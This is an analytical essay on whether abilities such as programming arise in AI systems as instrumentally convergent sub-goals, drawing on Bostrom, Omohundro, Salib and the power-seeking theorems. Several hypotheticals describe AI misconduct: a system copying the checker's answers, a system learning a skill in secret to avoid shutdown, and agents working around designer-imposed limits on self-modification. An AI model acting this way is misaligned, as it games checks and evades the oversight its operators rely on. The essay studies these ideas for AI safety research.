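# Whether general capabilities such as coding emerge as instrumentally convergent sub-goals

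## What does it mean for an ability to arise as a sub-goal?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, or sub-goal, because it helps to reach something else. For example, one person may want to sail round the world and another to put four children through university, but a stranger who knew nothing about either person could still predict that both will try to get money.

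The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), applied it to artificial agents, building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement, the improvement of an agent's own reasoning and knowledge, as one of the means. An agent that thinks better is more likely to achieve its goal, almost whatever that goal is.

Programming seems a natural candidate for another instrumentally convergent sub-goal, because software is useful for so many things that an agent with almost any goal might have reason to learn to write it. Language models now write software very well. Did they learn to do so because programming is a useful means to other ends, without anyone training them in it? The answer depends on what "arise as a sub-goal" means, and people use the phrase for several quite different processes. To separate them, it helps to know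 how a model acquires abilities.

### How developers make a language model

Developers start with pre-training, in which they collect an enormous body of text and have the model predict it one word or fragment of a word at a time. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to make the right continuation more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model, called a base model, tends to continue a half-written computer program when given one, because its training text contained many programs.

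Next, in post-training, developers may show the model worked examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a software test. Reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

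*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the post-training of an open language model, introduced that name, along with a very simple rule. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the reward is

v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

where α is a fixed positive number. The rule has no term for how the model reached the answer. A correct answer earns α whether the model got there by elegant proof or by trying every case.

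*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes limits of RLVR. The method works only where a machine can verify the output objectively, as in mathematics and coding, and even there the check usually captures a narrow notion of quality. Successes may also be rare. If no attempt ever passes the check, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to strengthen. So RLVR depends heavily on what the model could already do, at least occasionally, when RLVR began.

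Direct training demonstrates, tests or rewards the ability itself. In reinforcement learning, direct training in programming means running the model's programs and rewarding those that work. In supervised fine-tuning, it means showing the model good solutions to programming tasks. In pre-training, it means having the model predict text that contains code, since every program in that text demonstrates programming.

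A base model whose training text included public code was directly trained in programming, even if nobody included the code for that purpose. People who say a model "was never trained to code" are usually making the much weaker claim that its developers ran no coding stage after pretraining.

### Four ways to become a programmer

Suppose a system's task is to solve mathematics problems, and after a year it programs much better than it did at the start. This improvement could have come about in at least four ways.

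An ability can arise as a sub-goal when an agent seeks it because it expects the ability to be useful. Suppose a system meets a problem about prime numbers that needs a search through millions of cases. It works out that a program could do the search, but that it doesn't know the relevant software library well enough to write one. So it reads the documentation, writes practice programs and saves notes for later problems. If it came to believe that it would never again be able to run a program, it would have no reason to keep practising.

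Training can reinforce an ability as a means to something else. Suppose developers apply RLVR to mathematics problems and let the system run code while it works, but check only the final answer. Some attempts happen to include a short program. Those attempts reach the right answer more often, so training makes the system more likely to write programs. Better programs lead to still more right answers, and after many rounds the system codes fluently without ever needing to aim at becoming a better programmer.

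In a year-end review that Willison (2025) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that models trained with RLVR "spontaneously develop strategies" such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. The strategies are spontaneous in that nobody had to specify them, but the reward for correct answers selected them.

The idea also applies to pre-training. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a model acquires many cognitive skills indirectly, because predicting the next word accurately requires them. For instance, to predict how a story continues, it helps to work out what the characters believe and what they are trying to do. Training rewards this skill only indirectly, by scoring the predictions it improves.

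An ability can also be **transferred** from other training. Suppose the system cannot run code and writes none during training, so code never contributes to a reward. It reasons in ordinary language and earns rewards for correct answers. After training, it does better on programming tests than before, perhaps because keeping track of conditions and checking one's steps matter in both activities.

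In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), for example, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also raised two models' scores on coding benchmarks, which surprised its authors. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), however, training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.

**Developers can train the ability on purpose.** If they want a mathematics system to program, they assemble coding tasks, run the system's programs against tests and reward the ones that pass. *AceReason-Nemotron* also includes an example of this. After the mathematics stage, its developers ran a second stage on code alone, and the coding scores rose further with almost no loss in mathematics. The finished models therefore learned to code by more than one route, as most models in use probably did.

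Strictly speaking, an ability is a sub-goal only if the agent sought it, because an instrumental goal is something an agent wants. In the other three histories, the system could learn to program without wanting to.

Reinforcement as a means comes close, though, since programming is a means there and grows because it is one. The argument for convergence also applies with little change. If programming helps to earn many different rewards, many different training runs should strengthen it, just as many different agents would have reason to seek it. The practical difference is that reinforcement stops when training stops, whereas a system that seeks abilities can keep adding to them after release, in situations its developers never planned for.

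There is no sharp border between abilities that training reinforces and abilities that a system seeks for itself, because training could also reinforce the seeking. For example, if attempts that began with an hour of reading documentation succeeded more often, reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit of seeking abilities, and the system would then seek them on its own.

Calling transfer a sub-goal stretches the term, but in informal discussion people often call capabilities "instrumentally convergent" when they mean only that many kinds of training improve them. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* mixes the two ideas, describing skills both as instrumental to the rewarded function and as a side effect of maximising it. These claims differ because a means has to contribute to the result, while a side effect doesn't. For example, if someone takes up swimming for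 pleasure and later finds stairs easier to climb, stair-climbing was not a sub-goal of swimming.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Bostrom expected cognitive enhancement to "emerge as an instrumental goal". Machine-learning researchers also often talk about emergence, but they usually mean something else by it.

The best-known definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A standard example is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

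Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such jumps may come from how researchers score answers, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the chance of getting each one right rises smoothly from 50% to 90% as models grow. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right rises from about 3% to about 59%, so a steady improvement looks like a leap when only fully correct answers count. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They found that a smoother measure improved even in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they doubted that scoring was the full explanation, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where there is no partial credit to give.

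Resolving the dispute about jumps would tell us little about sub-goals. A skill can appear suddenly with scale even when the training text is full of examples of it, or improve smoothly without anyone having trained it. Writers use "emergent" to mean both "appearing suddenly with scale" and "not trained for", and move between the two. *Large Language Models and Emergence* finds both meanings in the research literature. Wei and colleagues' own paper contains both, since it adds that the tasks were not explicitly included in pre-training.

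Rogers and Luccioni (2023) pointed out in *Position* that "not trained for" might mean that the model saw no relevant training data, or only that the developers did not know the data was there. Emergence is easy to show in the second sense. They noted that ChatGPT could produce plausible chess moves, but that the web is full of chess transcripts. They knew of no evidence for any emergent property in the first sense, because nobody had a method for tracing a model's outputs back to the evidence in its training text.

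Researchers can avoid that problem by controlling the training data from the start. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models without the targets for a particular skill, then put the targets back at various points and measured how much more training the skill took. The main comparison used models that got the targets back when their general predictive ability reached the level at which a model trained on the targets all along would have mastered the skill. In chess, these models needed only 30% as many tokens (units of text) to learn the skill as a same-size model starting from nothing. The figure was 24% for web text and 38% for SMILES, a notation for molecules.

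So general training replaced most, but not all, of the specific training. If the same is true of programming, a model with good general training would need only a little more to learn to program, but some of it would have to be on code.

### Two kinds of failure

The origin of abilities matters for safety because AI systems can go wrong in two broad ways.

A capability failure is a bad outcome that happens because the system was not competent enough to achieve its aim. For example, the mathematics system might make a mistake in its program and give an engineer the wrong figure for the load on a bridge.

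An alignment failure is a bad outcome caused by a system competently pursuing an aim its designers did not intend. For example, the mathematics system might find the file that holds the checker's answers and copy them without a mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction by listing unreliability, including flawed code and fabricated information, separately from loss of control. The distinction is imperfect because designers also intend their systems to be competent, as the forum post *Alignment and capabilities* points out. On one common definition of alignment, a chess program that wins more often is therefore better aligned as well as more capable.

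Anyone deciding which kind of failure to work on needs a view about where competence comes from. If it is a by-product of almost any serious training, many capability failures will become rarer whether or not safety researchers work on them, and the researchers' time is better spent on what systems aim at. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a forum post from the company Goodfire AI, makes roughly this case, arguing that general capabilities improve a model's score on very many training tasks, while good values take deliberate and precise engineering.

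The case is weaker if competence comes mainly from deliberate training. Developers train skills they can sell or check, so other skills may lag for years, including some that people depend on for safety. Fixing those capability failures could require work aimed specifically at them.

If systems seek abilities for themselves, a test before release shows only what a system could do when tested. Someone might judge a system safe because it cannot write a certain kind of program, but that judgment would hold only until the system had a reason to learn how.

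## Why would an agent with almost any goal want to become more capable?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will try to improve itself, whatever goal its builders gave it. The argument assumes only that the system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, according to *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper. The system could be a neural network or a theorem prover.

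Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot predicts the result of each available action and picks the one that best serves this goal. Most of its actions are chess moves, and a good move helps in only one game, but the robot could also change its own software. A better search algorithm would help in every later game, so such a change can be worth far more than any single move.

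The same reasoning applies to systems that do things other than play chess, such as folding laundry or proving theorems. They too have many tasks ahead of them, which they would do better with better software. Omohundro grants that many changes would damage a system, so the system first needs to understand how it works. If it has no good model of itself, it has a reason to build one through learning and study.

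*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies the same logic to companies, insect hives and bacteria. The exceptions are "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, because a system with that goal has no future tasks that an improvement could help with.

A software agent would do much of this self-improvement by programming. For example, it might rewrite a search algorithm and write tests to check whether the new version works. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro described a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own programming language and program, writes its own code, and watches that code run.

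But programming is not itself one of Omohundro's drives. It is relevant only because the agent is software. A human chess player can improve by studying old games, without writing any code.

A language model's abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can revise those numbers the way a programmer revises a chess program. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs may eventually learn to edit the numbers, or may design a more comprehensible kind of AI. A more ordinary way to change a model is to train it further, which also takes a lot of code. An agent built on a language model can also become more capable without changing these numbers, by writing itself tools and notes.

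### Bostrom's more cautious version

Omohundro calls self-improvement a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. Nearly everyone has an instrumental reason to fill in their tax returns, for example, but people wouldn't normally call that a drive.

Bostrom's 2012 definition is also more qualified. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. This allows for goals and situations in which it would not help, and Bostrom concludes only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

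Two of the values on Bostrom's list concern ability. One is cognitive enhancement, or improving one's intelligence, which here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The other is technological perfection, which means seeking more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs. For a software agent, Bostrom gives the example of more efficient algorithms, which would let it think faster on the same hardware.

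Programming could help an agent overcome the limits of its own reasoning and improve its technology. For example, the agent could write a program that checks a million cases, or develop a faster algorithm. However, the 2012 paper does not single out programming as a goal, and Bostrom's later list of "superpowers" is more useful for identifying particular skills.

Some agents have a stronger reason to become more capable than others. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice what would be useful to them, so the thesis should predict the behaviour of a superintelligence better than that of a weak system. Bostrom thinks the reason is strongest for an agent with nearly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence and then shape the future as it liked. Such an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly, while an agent that sorts invoices would gain much less from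 it.

Researchers still make this argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, lists self-improvement and greater knowledge of the environment among the goals that help an agent achieve almost any other goal.

### The value of information

Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information for much the same reasons, and here there is a formula. Suppose an agent chooses an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *s*, and its payoff is U(a, s). Before choosing, it could look at a signal *y* that carries some information about *s*. The value of that information is

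E_y[ max_a E[U(a, s) | y] ] − max_a E[U(a, s)],

where E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and max_a means that the agent takes the best action available. In the first term the agent sees the signal and then chooses. In the second it chooses without seeing it.

Suppose a mathematics system has one attempt at a problem and must choose between two methods. There is a 60% chance that only method A works and a 40% chance that only method B works. A right answer earns 10 points. Without more information, the system picks A, for an expected score of 6 points. If it could look up the right method in a manual that was always correct, it would earn 10 points, so the manual is worth 4 points.

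A manual that identified the type correctly 80% of the time would be worth 2 points, since the system would follow it and expect 8. One that was right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because information has value in this model only if it can affect a decision. Even when that manual pointed to B, the chance that A was right would still be about 55%, so the system would use A either way.

Information can't have negative value in the model either, because the agent is free to ignore it. Whatever the signal, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without it, so its best choice after seeing the signal is at least as good. Similarly, a new skill adds an option without removing any, so the agent's best option can't get worse.

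Real agents can nevertheless end up worse off by learning more. The formula leaves out what the agent gives up to get the information, so reading a manual that adds 4 points is a net loss if it takes time and effort worth 5. Bostrom also mentions that the model assumes the agent has no feelings about knowledge for its own sake, whereas someone halfway through a detective novel might prefer not to learn the ending.

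The model also assumes that other agents cannot see into this one. If robbers know that a bank clerk doesn't have the combination to the safe, they gain nothing by threatening the clerk. Once the clerk learns the combination and they find out, they do. Skills can be a liability in the same way. If a company would shut down any system that had learned to break into computers, a system that wanted to keep running would have a reason not to learn. (It would also have a reason to learn in secret.)

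### Abilities that are not worth having

Intelligence takes resources to maintain, so it is worth keeping only while there are decisions to improve. Bostrom illustrates this with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Some flaws in reasoning are also not worth fixing. An agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability can lose money to a bookmaker who offers it a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets faces little risk of this, so it may reasonably leave such beliefs uncorrected unless it values rationality for its own sake.

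For technology, Bostrom lists five reasons why even a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals might leave a capability undeveloped:

- It foresees no use for the capability.
- Development would cost too much for what it brings, perhaps because the agent cares little about the distant future.
- One of the agent's final values rules out that kind of research.
- The technology could threaten the agent's own stability. A world government, for instance, might avoid inventions that would help rebels.
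- The agent has made a binding commitment not to develop it.

These reasons apply fairly easily to programming. But a system that valued leaving its own code unchanged as an end in itself would have a reason not to rewrite it, even if rewriting it would help with all its other goals.

Omohundro doubts that designers could rely on this. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro imagines giving a system a kind of revulsion at changing its own source code, and predicts that it would look for a way around the revulsion, such as building a separate agent to run the improved code. That would work if the system objected only to editing itself, but a system that objected equally to having anything else do the job would have no motive to look for a workaround. Bostrom's exception therefore holds, but designers would have to specify the value well enough to cover the workarounds, which could be hard.

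### When learning pays for itself

Cost is probably the most common reason not to learn something, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a skill takes time C to learn and saves time s on each task, and the agent has N tasks ahead of it. If time is all that matters, learning pays when

N × s > C.

If an agent takes 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to learn programming and then saves 10 minutes per task, it breaks even after 240 tasks. With 1,000 tasks ahead, it saves a net 7,600 minutes, or about 127 hours. If it waits until only 500 tasks remain, the net saving falls to 2,600 minutes, and with 200 left it would lose 400. Omohundro (2013) makes the same point in *Rational agents have universal drives*, arguing that an efficiency improvement takes resources once but brings benefits for a lifetime, so a system gains more the sooner it makes one.

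The argument for self-improvement depends heavily on the agent having a long future in which it keeps what it has learned. Suppose learning to program takes 40 hours and then saves 10 minutes per task. The agent would have to complete more than 240 tasks to save time overall. An agent with one task left would lose time by learning, and so would an agent that keeps nothing between sessions, unless it could complete that many tasks in a single session. Programming may be useful for almost every goal and still not be worth learning for such an agent.

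An uncertain future can also make a skill not worth learning. Suppose that after each task there is a 1% chance that the operators retire the system. It would then do 100 tasks on average, so the skill would save it 1,000 minutes, much less than the 2,400 it takes to learn. The arithmetic is the same for an agent that will certainly run forever but cares 1% less about each task than about the one before. Learning the skill would be worthwhile only if that discount were below 1 in 240, or about 0.4% per task.

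Bostrom, however, suggests that advanced software agents might be able to download skills. If so, one copy of a system could learn to program and pass the skill to the rest, and the 240 tasks could be split among 240 copies, one each. But the copy that learned would have to care about the others' work or expect something in return.

Besides saving time, a program can do some tasks that would be impossible without one, such as searching through more cases than anyone could check by hand. If the agent cares enough about one such task, spending the 40 hours may be worthwhile.

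Even then, the agent may not need to learn anything itself. Bostrom points out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence and knowledge. Suppose our agent can have a coding tool write its programs, and explaining the job and checking the result takes 2 minutes. The tool then saves 8 minutes per task without the 40 hours of study. Learning to program would save only 2 more minutes per task, so the break-even point for learning rises from 240 tasks to 1,200.

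This weakens the case for expecting agents to try to learn programming themselves. Almost any agent could use good programs, but it can often get them from someone else. Agents have the most reason to learn if their tools are expensive or unreliable, if other people might cut off their access to those tools, or if they can't tell a good program from a bad one without knowing how to write one.

### Would the improved agent still want the same thing?

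A change that makes an agent more capable might also change its goals. Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals intact as a convergent instrumental value too, so an agent can have reasons both for and against the same change. Omohundro also noted that a self-modification that subtly altered a system's goals would make it behave badly, by its current standards, from then on. He expected systems to study themselves and deliberate carefully before changing anything.

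Salib (2024), a legal scholar, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs that could improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. The usual case for worrying about advanced AI rests on three premises: capable systems can have almost any goal, they tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goal is, and giving them the right goal is hard. Salib points out that the first two apply whoever builds the system. The third needs a separate argument, because an AI could perhaps pass its goals on to a successor more easily than people can give theirs to an AI. Salib argues that it would be roughly as hard, so an AI considering whether to build a better AI faces much the same danger as people do.

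Suppose an AI that makes paper clips considers creating a more capable successor. If it gives the successor a copy of its own training objective, and that objective counts only the clips a system makes itself, the two will compete for metal and the successor will win. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because a developer who rewarded a system whenever anyone made a paper clip would teach it very little. Exact copies of an AI could become rivals for the same reason.

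The first AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared score. Salib argues that this would fail too, because a system may have learned to pursue something that coincided with reward during training, rather than the score itself. Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation.

In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let the system open more chests. The researchers then put the system in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

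The paper-clip maker might likewise have come to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but that would be a disaster by the first AI's values. The first AI also couldn't simply copy its preference for bending into the successor, because the preference would be spread across billions of parameters that it could not interpret.

All this restrains an AI only if it sees the risk. Salib expects AIs to learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to give a successor the right goals. Progress would then plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a forum post, similarly argues that an agent which knows alignment is hard should not make itself significantly more capable.

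The objection is a good one, but an agent may still have reason to improve itself even if doing so could change its goals. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of achieving its goal now, and would have a 60% chance after an improvement that left its goals intact. Suppose also that the improvement has a 30% chance of changing its goals, in which case the system would contribute nothing to the old ones. Improving still gives the original goal a 42% chance of success (0.7 × 0.6), more than double the current chance. In this example, the system should accept any risk of changed goals below two in three.

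A system that is already doing well has much less reason to gamble. If the improvement would raise its chance of success only from 90% to 95%, it should accept a risk of no more than about 5%. In either case, it should be more cautious if the successor might work against the old goal.

An agent could also become more capable in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation would need to align only a slightly more capable successor, not one vastly smarter than itself. It adds that AIs may find each other's minds easier to interpret than people do, since they might "think" in the same language. This makes each step easier, but errors can accumulate. If each step had an independent 99% chance of preserving the agent's goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps.

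An AI may also have no say in whether it builds a stronger one. Replying to KvmanThinking's (2025) question, *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, one forum member accepted that an AI might be unable to build a stronger AI that shared its values, but expected the makers of capable AIs to have them do the work anyway. Salib's plateau depends on what AIs would choose, and Salib agrees that people could push past it. Continued progress under human direction would therefore not refute Salib's argument, but would make it less important.

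The most important reply for programming is that many improvements put an agent's goals at little risk. Readers of the shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum suggested adding a calculator or a search engine, learning more about the world, or training narrow systems as helpers. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform what an AI can do. On this account, the argument concerns changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways.

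Learning to program will often fall outside that group. An agent that reads the documentation for a software library and saves some notes has not retrained itself, and the program it then writes to search for prime numbers has no goals of its own. An agent could therefore share all of Salib's fears about building a successor and still have good reason to improve its programming in this way. The risk returns if the agent acquires the skill through further training, since training can change its goals as well as its abilities.

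## Do the mathematical results show that agents will seek new abilities?

Several researchers have tried to turn Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments into theorems. The theorems support the limited claim that if an ability lets an agent reach more outcomes and acquiring it means giving up little, then agents with most goals would do best to acquire it. They don't show that programming is such an ability, and most of them describe agents that already make perfect decisions.

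### Resources that pay for themselves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up these values, and follows the strategy that gives the highest total.

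An agent that doesn't care what happens in one of the regions may still act there to get resources that it can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a strategy in such a region a "cheap lunch" if it brings in new resources and eventually replaces any it uses, as when solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them. Their main theorem shows that if the resources from a cheap lunch let the agent do better in the other regions than it could have done without extra resources, every optimal strategy includes some action that gains resources in the region the agent doesn't care about. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about that region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

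In their toy example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a digit. The agent burns every digit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about if the other regions have enough 0s to flip.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources broadly enough to include technology, which they treat as something an agent must have before it can take certain actions. Their model could treat a skill the same way. Suppose an agent must know how to program before it can run a large search, and it can learn programming only by studying in a region it has no other interest in. If the search would lead to a better final result, every optimal strategy includes studying there.

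However, the agent in this model can take as many steps as it likes without penalty, because only the final state counts. In the earlier break-even calculation, the hours spent learning were the only reason not to learn.

The agent also knows the best strategy from the start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that their model can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, for example by letting an agent act more often once it holds certain resources. They suggest that an incentive to become more rational might appear only in a model of agents with limited reasoning, and they leave that model to future work.

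### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a more standard model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states and, in each state, a set of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much as one now. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward on average.

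Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an optimal agent starting there would do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_{R∼D}[ V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Here R is a reward function drawn from a distribution D, and V\*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent had no control over it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

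For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn at random from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The theorem compares two actions, *a* and *b*, that are available in the same state. It applies only if swapping the labels of some states can turn every future that can follow *b* into a future that can follow *a*. The futures after *a* then include a copy of the futures after *b*, and possibly others. The agent must also be unable to reach any of these states except through *a* or *b*.

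Under these conditions, *a* tends to be optimal. This means that if you take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions make *a* better than *b* as make *b* better than *a*. The proof pairs off each version that makes *b* better with one that makes *a* better, obtained by swapping the labels.

This version holds for any discount factor, but it requires the futures to match step for step, which is a hard condition to satisfy. A second theorem requires a match only among the situations the agent could end up in, but it applies only to agents that care solely about their average reward over an unlimited future.

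An agent in this model can't become cleverer, because it already follows the best possible policy, even if no real agent could have found it. An ability can appear in the model only as a state from which the agent can reach more outcomes, such as having learned to program.

Turner and colleagues recognise that this leads to odd results. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore define a second kind of POWER for an agent that can use only the policies it knows about. In their example with five possible endings and rewards again uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach three of the endings, and to 5/6 once it has learned how to reach all five.

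This example is the closest the formal work comes to addressing cognitive enhancement. Under the definition, the agent gains power by learning. But the example doesn't show that the agent would choose to learn, because learning is not one of its available actions.

### An agent that could learn to program

A small example shows what these results imply for a skill. Suppose an agent can take outcome A at once, or spend one step learning to program and then pick among outcomes B, C and D. The utility of each outcome is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies anything it gets a step later by a discount factor d. Learning is best when

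d × max(u_B, u_C, u_D) > u_A.

The chance that a uniform draw between 0 and 1 falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. So the probability that learning is best equals the average of the left-hand side. The largest of three draws averages 3/4, so this probability is 0.75d.

Without discounting, three-quarters of agents would do best to learn. The share falls to 67.5% at d = 0.9 and to under half once d is below 2/3. If the skill led to n outcomes instead of three, the probability would be d × n/(n + 1). An agent with d = 0.6 would therefore have at most a 60% chance of preferring to learn, however many outcomes programming made available. If the skill led to only one outcome, the chance would be at most one half for any value of d.

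The delay breaks the symmetry that Turner and colleagues' first theorem requires. If reaching A also took two steps, the futures would match, and learning would be best with probability 0.75 at every discount factor.

Having more options is not always worth a detour either. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with access to three endings, and another leads to a state with access to only two of those. The first state has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but moving there is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. Learning to program before writing a letter is a similar detour.

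### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely follow optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument requires retargetability rather than optimality. A decision-maker is retargetable if people can redirect it by changing its settings, such as the reward function used to train it.

The simplest illustration of these results is the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so survival is the best choice in twice as many cases.

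The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, X and Y. Suppose that every setting that leads to X can be shuffled in n different ways into a setting that leads to Y, and that no two of these shuffles produce the same setting. Then among the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times as many lead to Y as to X. In the programming example without discounting, the utility of A can be swapped with that of B, C or D, so the ratio is three to one, which agrees with the probability of 0.75.

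The theorem also covers a decision-maker that ignores utilities and picks an ending at random. In Pac-Man it would survive two times out of three, and in the programming example it would learn to program three times out of four. Such a tendency therefore doesn't suffice to show that an agent wants an ability, since random choice would produce it too. The theorem excludes what Turner and Tadepalli call a "stubborn" decision-maker, which does the same thing whatever its settings.

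Retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. The result can therefore apply to abilities that training reinforces as a means to a rewarded result, as well as to abilities that an agent seeks. Suppose developers could reward a model for any one of a hundred results, ninety of which require writing a program. If training reliably produces a model that achieves the rewarded result, most of the developers' choices will produce a model that programs.

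But training can't do that with a model that never writes a working program. In practice, such a model would be as hard to retarget as the decision-maker that ignores its settings. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable. If so, the tendency should grow stronger as methods improve.

### What can a count of possible goals predict?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the use of these theorems as evidence that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals from the claim that agents will therefore pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help most people with their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law.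 An argument for catastrophe also needs a third claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone else.

Much of this doesn't affect the claim about abilities. An agent can learn to program without harming anyone, so its scruples would rarely stop it, and we can predict that it will learn without assuming that it will go to extremes. It may still not pursue an ability that would be useful, mainly because learning takes time and effort.

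Another of Thorstad's objections supports the case for programming. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although we want to know how systems will behave given those people's choices. Designers who would try hard to prevent a system from seeking power would usually be glad if it programmed better. Taking designers into account therefore makes it more likely that AI systems will program well, although partly because designers would train the skill on purpose.

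Thorstad's objection to shuffling is more damaging. An agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but it doesn't show that the original person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more shuffles that favour a crime without making a crime any more likely. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, likewise cautions that these theorems describe tendencies across possible goals and establish nothing about any particular agent.

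Likewise, an agent trained to want A has no reason to learn a new ability such as programming just because most shuffles of its utilities would favour B, C or D. Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles are more likely than others, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A partial reply is that the goals of a general-purpose assistant do vary, because different users ask it for different things. One could count the tasks people give it. If most of them would go better with a program, the assistant would often have reason to write one. But that prediction would rest on evidence about the tasks, and the theorem would add little.

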